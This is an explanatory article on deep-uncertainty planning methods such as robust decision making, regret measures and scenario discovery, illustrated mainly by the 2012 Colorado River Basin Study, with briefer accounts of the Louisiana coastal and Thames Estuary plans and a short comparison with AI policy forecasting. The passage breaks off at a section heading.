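# How deep-uncertainty planning fared on the Colorado River, the Louisiana coast and the Thames, and what that implies for AI governance

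## Deep uncertainty and the three plans

Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its possible outcomes are, or what those outcomes are worth. Deep-uncertainty planning is a family of methods for such situations, which specialists call "decision making under deep uncertainty" (DMDU). Planners who use these methods test candidate policies in many possible futures, rather than designing one policy around a best forecast as conventional planners do. They look for a policy that works acceptably in most of those futures, or that they can change in time when it stops doing so.

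In 2012 three public bodies completed large plans of this kind. The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven western states examined the water supply of the Colorado River up to 2060. Louisiana's Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority (CPRA) chose projects for a coast that is turning into open water. England's Environment Agency planned the tidal flood defences of London and the Thames estuary to the end of the century. Enough time has passed to trace each plan from analysis to rules, budgets and construction, or to the point where it stalled.

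### Risk and deep uncertainty

Car insurers deal in risk. They don't know which drivers will crash next year, but they have records of many past accidents and broadly agree on the odds. Water agencies often treat rivers the same way. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), analysts run a set of possible streamflow sequences through a simulation of the river and its reservoirs, then count how often something bad happens. If a reservoir falls too low to generate power in 12 of 100 sequences, the risk is 12 percent.

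The percentage depends on which sequences went into the set, and every set rests on an assumption about the future. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012) used four sets of flows to calculate how often Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, would drop below 1,000 feet above sea level between 2041 and 2060 if nobody took further action.

| Assumption behind the set of flows | Share of years with Lake Mead below 1,000 feet |
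| --- | --- |
| The river behaves as it did over roughly the past 100 years | 7% |
| The river behaves as it did over nearly 1,250 years of reconstructed flows | 9% |
| Wet and dry spells follow the long reconstruction, but yearly amounts stay closer to those of the past century | 16% |
| The climate keeps warming, as in 112 climate-model projections | 44% |

Every row uses the same dams, simulation model and range of assumed water demand. Only the flows differ, and the risk in the last row is six times the risk in the first. A manager who trusted the first row could reasonably put off expensive projects that would be urgent if the last row were right. More computing does not help decide which row to believe. The Bureau also gave a pooled figure of about 19 percent, which equals the average of the four rows, but it is a probability only for someone who thinks the four assumptions are equally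 likely.

The historical record does not settle the matter either. Hydrologists describe the Colorado by its natural flow at Lees Ferry, Arizona, meaning the water that would pass that point if nobody upstream stored or used any. They measure it in million acre-feet (maf); one acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) gives an average of 14.6 maf a year for 1906–2024, 13.0 for 1988–2024 and 12.4 for 2000–2024. All three averages are correct, but a planner has to decide which period the next thirty years will resemble. Hydrologists expect the river to get drier, but they do not know how much or how fast, and they have no agreed way to estimate the probabilities.

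Planners also face disagreement about values. In *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning*, Smith, Zagona and colleagues (2022) count conflicting objectives and priorities as part of deep uncertainty on the Colorado. Even with a perfect flow forecast, farmers, cities, tribes and power customers would still disagree about who should bear the shortages.

Deep-uncertainty planners respond by asking under which conditions a strategy fails, and leave open how probable those conditions are. In the 2012 study, analysts found that Lake Mead's falls below 1,000 feet were closely associated with two conditions at Lees Ferry: a long-run average flow below 15.0 maf, and droughts of eight years or more. Readers can compare that flow threshold with the 12.4 maf average since 2000 without first choosing a row of the table. The analysts used robust decision making (RDM), a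 method from the research organisation RAND for finding where strategies fail and then revising them. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues, 2019) presents the seven-state study as one of its two worked cases.

Choosing the futures still takes judgement. When the Bureau of Reclamation returned to these methods for its 2026 review of the river's operating rules, it assembled 400 flow sequences. It discarded 996 of the 5,600 candidates from one source because the flows looked implausibly wet. About half of the final 400 are drier than the 1988–2024 average. A strategy that meets its goal in 60 percent of those futures therefore does not have a 60 percent chance of success, and the Bureau does not claim that it does. It uses the percentages to rank strategies, which is easier to defend, although a different set of futures could still reorder strategies with similar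 scores.

### The three agencies and what they had to decide

The Colorado supplies nearly 40 million people and about 5.5 million acres of farmland in Arizona, California, Colorado, Nevada, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming, and a 1944 treaty gives Mexico a share. Together, the users hold rights to more water than the river carries in an average year. The Bureau of Reclamation manages the river for the federal Department of the Interior. According to its project page, the Bureau proposed a joint study with the states in June 2009, and the work ran from January 2010 to December 2012. *Secretary Salazar Releases Colorado River Basin Study* (2012) notes that Congress had authorised the study and that the Bureau and the states paid for it together. The study estimated the gap between supply and demand through 2060 and tested ways of closing it. It put the gap at about 3.2 million acre-feet by 2060,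 based on the middle of the supply projections and the middle of the demand projections. The study had no construction money to allocate, and it "did not result in a decision" about how to close the gap. The sponsors added a disclaimer to stop anyone from using its assumptions against a state in court. The Interior Department can force cuts on Arizona, California and Nevada but has no comparable authority over the four states upstream, the journalist Rachel Becker reports in *Federal Colorado River plan leaves states guessing every two years*.

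Louisiana has lost more than 4,800 square kilometres of coastal land since the 1930s, and without large-scale action it could lose about 4,500 more within fifty years. After Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, the state legislature created CPRA to consolidate coastal work and required it to write and update a comprehensive plan, according to the magazine 64 Parishes. The first plan, in 2007, was largely conceptual. For the 2012 edition, CPRA used models to rank and select projects, according to Restore the Mississippi River Delta's *Louisiana Coastal Master Plan*. Unlike the Colorado planners, CPRA therefore had to choose which barrier island, marsh, levee and house-raising projects the state should pay for over fifty years, at a total cost of $50 billion. The plan also had a formal route to approval. ForConstructionPros' *LA Legislature Considering $50 Billion Coastal Protection Plan* reports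 that the authority voted for it unanimously before it went to the legislature.

CPRA's funding was much less certain than its mandate. *Financing the Future*, an analysis of the plan's costs, points out that the $50 billion estimate is in 2010 dollars and leaves out the cost of operating and maintaining the flood defences. The state could expect between $20 billion and $50 billion over fifty years from eight funding sources, some of them only potential, and the low figure would cover less than half of the plan's cost.

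London's best-known protection against the sea is the Thames Barrier, a movable structure about 500 metres across, east of the city. Its designers meant it to last until 2030 and to withstand an event with a one-in-1,000 chance in any year, according to Canada in Changing Climate's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise*. The Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012), short for Thames Estuary 2100, is the strategy for managing tidal flooding from London out to Essex and Kent until the end of the century and beyond. The agency and its partners did not know how high extreme water levels would go, so they kept four packages of measures open. Each is an adaptation pathway, a sequence of actions in which a later step waits until a measured condition triggers it.

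The Environment Agency can build defences, but it cannot count on having the money. To receive its government flood-defence grant, it must also secure contributions from the businesses, landowners and infrastructure companies that benefit, and its *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* acknowledges a funding gap. Much of the riverside also belongs to other people. If an owner has let a flood wall fall into very poor condition, the agency can repair it and bill the owner, but it has no duty to make the repair.

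### Three levels of success

People who call a plan of this kind a success can mean quite different things. Three levels need separate names:

1. The analysis was used. The people weighing the options relied on its results, and those results shaped what they considered or dropped.
2. The plan was adopted. A body with authority over the matter made it official, by a vote, a law or a formal decision.
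3. The action was carried out and survived. Someone spent the money, enforced the rule or built the structure, and the action outlasted a change of government or of conditions.

A plan can succeed at one level without reaching the next. The 2012 Colorado study could succeed only at the first level because its sponsors had ruled out a decision from the start. Louisiana succeeded at the second level when it adopted plans that included the Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion, a project to send river sediment into shrinking marsh, but failed at the third when it later cancelled the project.

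The Colorado's newest rules are an in-between case, because they have been adopted but it is not yet clear whether they will survive. The Bureau of Reclamation used deep-uncertainty analysis to compare the options. Its *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026) records that the seven states did not reach a long-term agreement. The federal government therefore acted alone. In August 2026 it issued operating guidelines for 2027–2028 within a ten-year framework, according to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026). Utah Public Radio's *The new Colorado River rules are in effect* (2026) reports that the rules took effect on October 1 and that Nevada has already sued over them.

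The third level needs to be applied carefully to plans designed to change. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the first full update of the Thames plan moved the deadline for deciding how to replace the Thames Barrier from 2050 to 2040. The plan was meant to allow such changes, so this one is not a failure. The plan would fail at the third level if the agency stopped measuring, or if 2040 came and nobody decided. The levels also measure only whether analysis had an effect. A government can carry out a well-tested plan faithfully and still face a future that none of the simulations included.

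### Why anyone compares these plans with AI policy

Forecasts of the course of artificial intelligence differ at least as much as the rows of the Lake Mead table. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, sets out a scenario in which AI systems surpass the best humans at every cognitive task by the end of 2027. *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI's transformative effects on the economy and society will take decades. The two groups also disagree about how the system works, which is the first item in the definition of deep uncertainty. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect AI to speed up AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slow pace at which organisations adopt new technology to set the limit.

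Legislators have to write rules before either camp has won the argument, and rules that fit one forecast may be useless or very costly under the other. A method that needs no agreed forecast is therefore appealing. In principle, an analyst could test a licensing rule or a reporting duty under both forecasts, find the conditions in which it fails, and recommend measures that work tolerably under either.

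The comparison could fail in two places. The first is the uncertainty, because AI companies read forecasts and regulations and change what they do in response, whereas rain does not respond to a reservoir plan. The second is the institutions. The Environment Agency can repair a neglected flood wall, and CPRA answers to a legislature that ordered it to plan. The Colorado study had neither kind of backing, and the seven states that paid for it with the Bureau still have not agreed on how to share the river's reduced flow.

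## How robust decision making works

In a conventional analysis of a water shortage, hydrologists estimate the probability of each level of river flow, economists work out what each policy would cost at each level, and the analyst recommends the policy with the lowest expected loss, which is the average loss weighted by those probabilities. On the Colorado, this procedure gets stuck at the first step because the recommendation depends on which row of the Lake Mead table the parties believe. A state that dislikes the recommended policy can attack the forecast instead of discussing the policy.

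In robust decision making (RDM), analysts start from a proposed strategy and look for the conditions in which it fails. Two states that disagree about how dry the Colorado will become can still agree that a plan fails once the average flow drops below, say, 13 million acre-feet a year, provided they accept the same simulation model. They then only have to settle whether a river that dry is plausible enough to be worth guarding against. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that seeking predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, on problems such as climate change. This argument applies where reliable probabilities are unavailable.

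### The loop

The work begins with framing. Analysts and the parties to the decision draw up four lists, which specialists abbreviate as XLRM:

- X, the external uncertainties, such as river flow and growth in demand
- L, the policy levers, such as cuts in use, wastewater recycling or desalination
- R, the relationships that connect actions to results, usually in the form of a simulation model
- M, the measures of success, such as reservoir levels, shortages and cost

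A good deal is already settled at this point, because nothing missing from the lists can turn up in the results.

Next, the analysts simulate every strategy in every future, where a future is one complete set of assumptions about the uncertainties. Ten strategies in 1,000 futures give 10,000 results. The analysts don't assign probabilities to the futures at this stage. Each run estimates what would follow if its assumptions held, so the model's users need to believe that it gets those consequences roughly right, but not that any particular run describes what will happen.

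The third step is to find where a strategy fails. The parties set a goal, and the analysts separate the results that meet it from those that miss it, then look for what the failures have in common. RAND's *Addressing Climate Change in Local Water Agency Plans* describes how researchers did this with the El Dorado Irrigation District, a water agency in California's Sierra Nevada. The agency's long-term plan looked highly reliable if the climate stayed as it had been and the agency carried out everything it intended. But the plan showed significant vulnerabilities when they tested it in more than 50 futures, which differed in climate, urban growth and whether important new water supplies became available.

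Knowing where a plan fails is useful mainly for repairing it. In *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, Bryant (2009) writes that the purpose of searching for these failures is to help decision makers hedge against the conditions that lead to unacceptable outcomes. A hedge may be something to build now, or something to prepare now and build only if a measurement, such as a reservoir level, crosses a threshold agreed in advance. The analysts then test the revised strategy against the same futures, and often against new ones chosen to be difficult for it.

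Finally, the analysts show the trade-offs to the decision makers. A typical display plots the cost of each strategy against the share of futures in which it fails, or shows which strategy does best under which conditions. Slides on the US government's Climate Resilience Toolkit list questions that such displays should help answer, including which actions are necessary now to keep future options open and which can wait. The decision makers may pick a strategy, or they may object that the goal is wrong or that an obvious option is missing, in which case the analysts return to framing the problem. Most studies go through these steps more than once.

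### Regret and satisficing

To rank strategies that do well in some futures and badly in others, analysts need an overall score for each one. Robustness means how well a strategy does across many futures, but analysts measure it in several ways, which can produce different rankings.

Suppose the users of a river must choose between no cuts in water use, moderate cuts and deep cuts. They consider four futures, in which the river's average flow is 15, 13.5, 12 or 10.5 million acre-feet a year. The table shows the loss in each case, in arbitrary units that combine the harm from the cuts and from any shortage.

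| Strategy | 15 maf | 13.5 maf | 12 maf | 10.5 maf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cuts | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Moderate cuts | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Deep cuts | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Deep cuts cause a loss of 3 units at any river flow. Making no cuts causes no loss if the river runs high and a loss of 6 units if it runs very low.

Regret is the gap between a strategy's result in a future and the best result that any listed strategy achieves in that same future. Write L(s, f) for the loss of strategy s in future f. Then:

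regret(s, f) = L(s, f) − min L(s′, f)

where the minimum runs over every strategy s′ on the list. At 12 maf the best available result is the loss of 2 under moderate cuts. No cuts would lose 3 there, so their regret in that future is 1. The minimax regret rule looks at each strategy's largest regret and picks the strategy for which that figure is smallest.

To satisfice is to settle for a result that is good enough. The satisficing measure of robustness is the share of futures in which a strategy meets a set goal. If the goal is a loss of at most g, then:

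share(s) = (number of futures in which L(s, f) ≤ g) ÷ (number of all futures)

With g set at 3, the two measures give these results.

| Strategy | Regret at 15, 13.5, 12 and 10.5 maf | Largest regret | Share of futures with a loss of at most 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cuts | 0, 0, 1, 3 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Moderate cuts | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Deep cuts | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 4/4 |

Minimax regret selects moderate cuts, which are at most 1 unit worse than the best choice in any future. Satisficing selects deep cuts, the only strategy that keeps the loss within 3 in every future. Both calculations use the same losses, so the results differ only because the measures differ, and choosing the measure is part of the decision.

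The two measures give different results because satisficing counts any loss from 0 to 3 units as a success. Deep cuts do badly on regret because they impose 3 units of loss even when the river runs high and nobody needs them, but satisficing doesn't penalize that loss. Nor does it account for how far a strategy misses the goal. In the driest future, making moderate cuts exceeds the 3-unit limit by 1 and making no cuts exceeds it by 3, yet both strategies score 3/4.

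This is reasonable when the goal marks a physical limit, such as the reservoir level below which a city's intake pipe draws air. It is harder to defend when g is a round number that a committee chose. If the committee had chosen 2 instead of 3, the shares would be 2/4 for no cuts, 3/4 for moderate cuts and 0/4 for deep cuts, and deep cuts would drop from first place to last. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) cites a series of earlier papers in which the relative robustness of the options also varied with the measure. Agreeing on the measure before seeing which strategy it favours could help parties avoid a dispute.

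Planners could revise the moderate strategy to create a fourth, which starts with moderate cuts and switches to deep cuts if the river turns out as dry as in the last column. If the switch were immediate, the losses would be 1, 1, 2 and 3. The new strategy would meet the goal in all four futures, as deep cuts do, and its largest regret would be 1, as with moderate cuts, so the measures would no longer conflict. (Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open "option value".) But a real switch takes time, and if the delay raised the last loss from 3 to 3.5, the strategy would miss the goal in the driest future and its share would fall back to 3/4. How well an adaptive strategy works therefore depends on how quickly somebody notices the change and acts on it.

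Analysts can bring probabilities back in at the end, to work out what someone would have to believe to prefer one strategy to another. Suppose the three wetter futures are equally likely. Deep cuts then have a lower expected loss than moderate cuts only if the driest future has a probability above 62.5 percent. Moderate cuts have a lower expected loss than no cuts if that probability is anything above zero, and the two tie at zero. Two states that put the probability of the driest future at 10 and 40 percent don't have to settle that disagreement to choose among these three options, because moderate cuts have the lowest expected loss at both figures.

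### How scenario discovery finds the failures

The table covers only four futures, so a reader can see that the driest one causes the problem. Nobody could find the pattern by reading through 1,000 futures that differ in average flow, length of drought, growth in demand and a dozen other respects. Analysts instead use scenario discovery, a statistical search for the conditions under which a strategy fails. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) describes the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM) as the predominant algorithm for this search. Statisticians devised PRIM in the 1990s to find regions of a dataset where some quantity is unusually high.

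Each future can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis for each uncertainty. PRIM starts with a box that encloses every point. It tests cutting a thin slice off each side, keeps the cut that most raises the share of failures among the remaining points, and repeats the process on the smaller box. The method is called "patient" because it removes only a thin slice at a time, which limits the damage from one badly placed early cut. When further cuts no longer help, the algorithm tests adding thin slices back, in case it has removed too much. The sides of the final box give a rule that people can read, such as "average flow below 13 maf and demand growing by more than 1 percent a year".

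Two numbers describe how good the box is:

coverage = failing futures inside the box ÷ all failing futures

density = failing futures inside the box ÷ all futures inside the box

Suppose a strategy fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and PRIM finds a box that contains 180 futures, of which 150 are failures. Coverage is 150/200, or 75 percent, and density is 150/180, or about 83 percent. The strategy fails in 20 percent of all futures but in only 50 of the 820 outside the box, about 6 percent, so the conditions that define the box account for most of the failures. The other 50 failures have a different explanation, and an analyst can run the search again to look for a second box among them. Like the Bureau of Reclamation's percentages, the 83 percent is a share of simulated futures, not a probability.

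Raising coverage tends to lower density, because a bigger box that catches more of the failures also takes in more futures in which the strategy works. The rule that defines the box should also be easy to understand. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for a software toolkit, includes a run on 882 futures, 89 of them of interest. The algorithm reports a box that holds 45 futures, all of them of interest, so density is 100 percent but coverage is only 51 percent. The rule has six conditions, all of which must hold. A member of a water board would have to keep all six in mind to use a rule that still misses about half of the cases of interest.

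Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, notes that PRIM searches only for higher density, and that coverage and ease of reading are considered afterwards. In practice, the software reports many alternative clusters with different mixes of the three, and the user picks one, according to lecture slides from the Cambridge Judge Business School (2020). Ter Horst and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from scenario planning of no more than three or four regions, each built on two or three uncertainties. They add that analysts often make these choices in meetings with stakeholders, so the algorithm has to finish within seconds or perhaps tens of seconds.

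Boxes also fit slanted boundaries poorly. A water system runs short when demand exceeds supply, so the higher the flow, the more demand it takes to cause a shortage. On a chart of flow against demand, the line between success and failure is therefore slanted. PRIM cuts only parallel to the axes, so it can follow that line only in steps. Ter Horst and colleagues tested an algorithm that cuts at an angle on artificial shapes with known boundaries, and it did not outperform PRIM or an established decision-tree method. Slanted cuts also produce rules that are hard to explain, because each condition is a weighted sum of several quantities, and few elected officials would want to use such a rule to defend a budget.

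### What people have to bring to the method

All of these figures are counts over the futures that analysts chose to run, so a different set could give a different answer. This is the main technical objection to the method. In the river example, if the driest future is dropped, all three original strategies meet the goal every time, and making no cuts ties with making moderate cuts on regret. McPhail and colleagues also describe an airport-planning experiment in which a fixed plan beat an adaptive one over a narrow range of future demand but lost to it over a wide range. Their own test, on a hypothetical town that pollutes a lake, was more reassuring, because changing the set of futures changed the robustness scores a lot but the ranking of the strategies only a little. One test on a simplified case is not conclusive, so careful analysts also try to leave no gaps in the set. The Bureau of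 Reclamation filled half of its 2026 set this way, using an algorithm that picked flow sequences as different as possible from those already chosen and from one another.

The goals have to come from outside the analysis. A simulation cannot show that a loss of 3 is tolerable and a loss of 4 is not, or whose losses should count. The single loss figure in the river example combines a farmer's fallow field with a city's dry taps, so somebody had to decide how to weigh one against the other. Analysts can report the two separately, which is more honest, but then the people choosing have to make the comparison themselves.

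People also have to supply the options. Scenario discovery may show that every listed strategy fails in a dry river, and an optimisation program may find better combinations of the listed measures, but neither will add a measure that the sponsors have ruled out. The choice of which options to list can also change how they rank against each other. Suppose the river example also includes an expensive desalination plant that pays for itself only in the driest future, with losses of 5, 5, 5 and 0. The best achievable result in the driest future is now 0, so the largest regret of moderate cuts rises from 1 to 4. Deep cuts stay at 3, and the plant has a largest regret of 5. Minimax regret now picks deep cuts, although the losses from moderate and deep cuts are unchanged and the plant itself is not chosen. Adding the plant does not change the satisficing shares of the other strategies, because each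 share depends only on how that strategy performs against the goal.

An interactive guide from RAND, written for the Bureau of Reclamation and other water agencies, is meant to help managers judge whether RDM is warranted for their study, choose techniques, and assemble the technical team and stakeholders they need. A manager who follows it may bring together the right people and produce a sound account of where the current plan fails. But whether any of those people can order a cut in water use or pay for a recycling plant depends on laws and budgets outside the analysis.

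## What the 2012 Colorado River Basin Study found

The Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states began the Colorado study in January 2010 and asked RAND to join two years later, according to the abstract of RAND's report, reprinted in Coyote Gulch's *Rand, Justice, Infrastructure, and Environment* (2013). For supply and demand, the sponsors used scenario planning, in which planners write contrasting accounts of the future and then put numbers to each. RAND's researchers looked for the conditions in which the system would fail to deliver its water, built software for combining possible remedies into portfolios, and tested the portfolios in thousands of futures. Two of the study's seven technical reports, on options and on system reliability, document much of this work, according to Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012) in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges*.

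### The futures and the tests of failure

The study represented supply with the four sets of flows in the Lake Mead table. The Bureau of Reclamation had always used a single demand projection in its long-term planning for the basin, but the study's sponsors drew up six. The population that depends on the river grows from about 40 million in 2015 to 49.3 million by 2060 in the slow-growth scenario and 76.5 million in the fastest-growth one. Yearly demand, including Mexico's share and losses such as evaporation, reaches 18.1 maf with slow growth and 20.4 maf with the fastest. Actual use and losses averaged 15.34 maf a year from 2002 to 2011.

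The operating rules for Lake Mead and Lake Powell, the other big reservoir, ran only to 2026, so the analysts made two assumptions about what might follow. Four sets of flows, six demand scenarios and two assumptions about the rules give 48 combinations. Because each set of flows contains over 100 sequences, the analysts ran the Colorado River Simulation System, the Bureau's model of the river and its reservoirs, more than 20,000 times.

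The sponsors and stakeholders agreed on tests of failure for water delivery, electricity, water quality, flood control, recreation and ecology. They treated two of these tests as indicators of the whole system's health. The first was whether Lake Mead fell below 1,000 feet in any month. The second was whether there was a "Lee Ferry deficit", which the analysts recorded whenever less than 75 maf flowed past Lee Ferry, the boundary between the Upper and Lower Basins, over ten consecutive years. The compact that divides the river forbids the four upstream states, Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming, to deplete the flow below that amount.

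Both indicators count years, so the pooled 19 percent for Lake Mead is the share of years that fail, averaged over all runs. The share of runs with at least one failing year must be higher, unless every run that fails does so in all twenty years.

Scenario discovery tied Lee Ferry deficits to an average flow below 15.0 maf and droughts of eight years or more, the same two conditions it tied to failures at Lake Mead. The analysts counted a drought as continuing while the average flow of the latest two years stayed below 15.0 maf, so a single wet year did not necessarily end it.

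The gap of 3.2 maf by 2060, which got most of the attention, is a much simpler figure than these. It leaves out the reservoirs, which can hold about 60 maf, or nearly four years of average flow. The Water Education Foundation reports that the gap could grow to as much as 7.7 maf. Neither number measures how often anyone would run short, because that depends on how much water is in storage when the dry years come.

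### From 150 ideas to four portfolios

Between November 2011 and February 2012, the sponsors invited the public to suggest remedies. They received more than 150, including a proposal to bring icebergs to southern California, and condensed them into about 30 representative options. For many of these, the study team estimated cost, yield and timing, and graded them from A to E on 14 other criteria, such as technical feasibility, energy needs and legal obstacles.

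| Option | Yearly cost per acre-foot | Yearly yield by 2060 (acre-feet) | Portfolios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farm water conservation | $150–750 | 1,000,000 | All |
| City and industrial water conservation | $500–900 | 1,000,000 | All |
| Reuse of municipal wastewater | $1,500–1,800 | 932,000 | All |
| Imports to Colorado's Front Range from the Missouri or Mississippi | $1,700–2,300 | 600,000 | A and B |
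| Covers on canals to cut evaporation | $15,000 | 18,000 | None |

All the options together would yield more than 11 million acre-feet (maf) a year by 2060. Without those that scored badly on feasibility or reliability, the total drops to about 7 maf.

The team combined the options into four portfolios. For Portfolio B, it favoured proven technology with a dependable long-term yield, including ocean desalination and the pipeline from the Missouri or Mississippi. For Portfolio C, it favoured options that use little energy. Portfolio C relies more on conservation and reuse, and includes an Upper Basin water bank, in which upstream users would set aside water they saved. Portfolio A contains every option in B or C, and Portfolio D contains only the options in both.

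In the simulations, the model started an option only when a particular failure threatened, so a portfolio cost less in a wet future than in a dry one. All four portfolios relied heavily on farm and city conservation. Desalination, wastewater reuse and imports were used mainly in the driest futures.

### What the portfolios achieved and what they cost

The table gives the share of years between 2041 and 2060 in which each failure occurred. The last two columns use only the flows from the climate models.

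| Strategy | Lake Mead below 1,000 feet, all flows | Lake Mead below 1,000 feet, warming climate | Lee Ferry deficit, warming climate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further action | 19% | 44% | 18% |
| Portfolio A | 3% | 11% | 3% |
| Portfolio B | 3% | 11% | 8% |
| Portfolio C | 5% | 17% | 4% |
| Portfolio D | 6% | 18% | 11% |

Every portfolio cuts the failures at Lake Mead by more than half. Portfolio B protects Lake Mead as well as the larger Portfolio A does, and Portfolio C does nearly as well as A at Lee Ferry, largely because of the water bank. Choosing between B and C is therefore partly a choice between favoring the lower states and favoring the upper states, which running the model again could not settle.

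No portfolio removed the danger, even when the analysts assumed that every option in Portfolio A would start as soon as it became available. By keeping reservoirs fuller, the portfolios also made damaging releases below Hoover Dam slightly more likely.

In 2060 the portfolios would cost $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year, in 2012 dollars, if the river's flows resembled those of the past century. With the climate-model flows, they would cost $3.6 billion to $5.8 billion. These figures use the middle flow sequence in each set, and drier sequences can cost more. The unit costs behind them are rough. Circle of Blue's *Major Federal Study Sets Foundation for Colorado River Basin’s Future*, which gives a range of $2 billion to $7 billion, advises readers to use the estimates mainly for comparing options. It also calls the mix of solutions the most disputed part of the study. The study team estimated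 conservation for the whole basin without checking what particular cities or irrigation districts could manage, and some stakeholders did not accept all of the team's ratings.

The analysts estimated that a portfolio costing billions of dollars a year would let the system withstand a long-run average flow of roughly 14.5 maf a year, down from 15.0 maf without it. The system could also withstand an eight-year dry spell about 1 maf a year more severe.

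### The river since 2012

A fair comparison has to use natural flow at Lees Ferry throughout. (The study also gives an average of 16.4 maf for the whole basin, and setting recent Lees Ferry flows against that figure would exaggerate the decline.)

| Natural flow at Lees Ferry | Average, maf a year |
| --- | --- |
| Danger line without further action | 15.0 |
| Danger line with a portfolio in place | about 14.5 |
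| Middle projection from the climate models | about 13.7 |
| Actual flow, 2000–2024 | 12.4 |
| Actual flow, 2012–2021 | 11.8 |

The third row is the 15.0 maf average reduced by 9 percent, the decline that the study reports for that set of flows. The last row comes from the Bureau's 2026 draft environmental impact statement, which identifies 2012–2021 as the worst decade on record. Press reports on the final statement give about 12.9 maf a year since 2000, which is 0.5 maf more than the figure on the Bureau's hydrology page for 2000–2024. Both figures are below every projection and danger line in the table.

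The row for 2012–2021 is the better test, because the study's analysts already knew the river had been low since 2000. In the decade that began as they finished, the flow was 3.2 maf a year below their danger line and nearly 2 maf below the middle of the driest of their four sets. Anyone who relied on the pooled results, three-quarters of them based on past flows, would have expected a much wetter river.

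Ten years is still a short sample for a long-run condition, since the study measured its driest futures over the 49 years from 2012 to 2060. For the average over that period to reach 15.0 maf, the river would have to carry about 15.8 maf a year from 2022 onwards, well above the 14.6 maf average for 1906–2024. That is possible but would be surprising. Based on tree rings and climate models, Salehabadi (2020) reports that significantly more severe droughts than the present one are plausible and increasingly likely.

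The drought condition is harder to check because it requires the flow for each year. A decade averaging 11.8 maf could include two consecutive wet years that averaged more than 15.0 maf, which would split it into two shorter droughts under the study's definition.

The analysts did simulate rivers this dry. They looked separately at futures in which the flow averaged less than 14 maf a year through 2060 and the worst eight-year stretch averaged less than 11 maf. In those futures, without further action, Lake Mead fell below 1,000 feet in 71 percent of the years from 2041 to 2060, and the Lee Ferry deficit occurred in 30 percent. Flow in the decade to 2021 was so low that the river would have to average about as much as it did in 1906–2024 from then until 2060 to keep the whole period's average at 14 maf.

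Those percentages describe a period that has not begun, so nobody can yet check them against what happens. But the reservoirs are already in trouble. Inside Climate News' *Colorado River Faces ‘Devastating Consequences’ If Another Dry Winter Lands, Experts Warn*, written after a winter of record-low snowpack, reports a projection that another warm, dry winter could leave them nearly empty. Even after a huge snowpack, they would return to historic lows in less than two years.

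So the vulnerability analysis has held up better than the headline gap between supply and demand, because its usefulness did not depend on correctly predicting how soon the river would dry.

### Did the study overstate demand?

In all six demand scenarios, the basin's demand for water in 2060 is far higher than its use when the study began. Demand exceeds the 2002–2011 average by about 2.8 maf under slow growth and about 5.1 maf under the fastest growth. Most of the headline gap of 3.2 maf between the middle projections of supply and demand came from this forecast growth, so the objection that the demand projections were too high matters a great deal. If use and losses had stayed at the 2002–2011 level, the gap would have been at most about 0.4 maf.

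Evidence on water use since then gives the objection some support. American Rivers' *Report confronts tough choices for the future of the Colorado River* (2021) quotes the water writer John Fleck, who put the Upper Basin's current use at about 4 maf a year, compared with the 7.5 maf the compact allots it. Fleck judged that, even if the river got no drier than in the first two decades of the century, the system would stabilise only if the Upper Basin stayed at 4 maf and the Lower Basin got used to about 6 maf. In all six scenarios, the Lower Basin's demand exceeds its basic share of 7.5 maf.

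Low use is weak evidence of low demand, though, because people cannot use water that isn't there. The study mentions periodic shortages across the Upper Basin, so use there may be as low as 4 maf partly because streams ran dry. Fleck's 6 maf for the Lower Basin is what the river could sustain, which may differ from how much people there want. A proper test would need yearly use figures and a record of who went short.

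The study may also have underestimated demand for irrigation water. Irrigated land shrinks across the basin in every scenario, but the study team concedes that plausible futures should include some in which it grows, since the world will need more food.

Lower demand in the Lower Basin would change the results for Lake Mead very little, because in the runs without further action the analysts held deliveries there to the 7.5 maf basic share under every demand scenario. Extra Lower Basin demand widened the gap between supply and demand and made the portfolios larger, since the team designed the portfolios to meet that demand, but it did not drain the simulated lake. Growth in Upper Basin demand drained it because water used upstream never reaches Lake Mead.

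The study reports that futures with climate-model flows did badly after 2040 regardless of the demand scenario. That result is only partly reassuring, because none of the six scenarios holds demand constant. Total demand in 2060 differs by only 2.3 maf between the lowest and highest scenarios, and a search for the causes of failure cannot show what would happen at demand levels outside the simulations. A seventh scenario, with use frozen at its recent level, would have taken little extra work and would have answered the critics directly.

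The river's average flow for 2000–2024 was 2.6 maf a year below the 15.0 maf benchmark, a shortfall almost as large as the demand that slow growth would have added by 2060. The sponsors were right that the basin faced an imbalance of millions of acre-feet, but it came sooner than their middle projections implied, and mostly because supply fell.

### Questions the sponsors kept out

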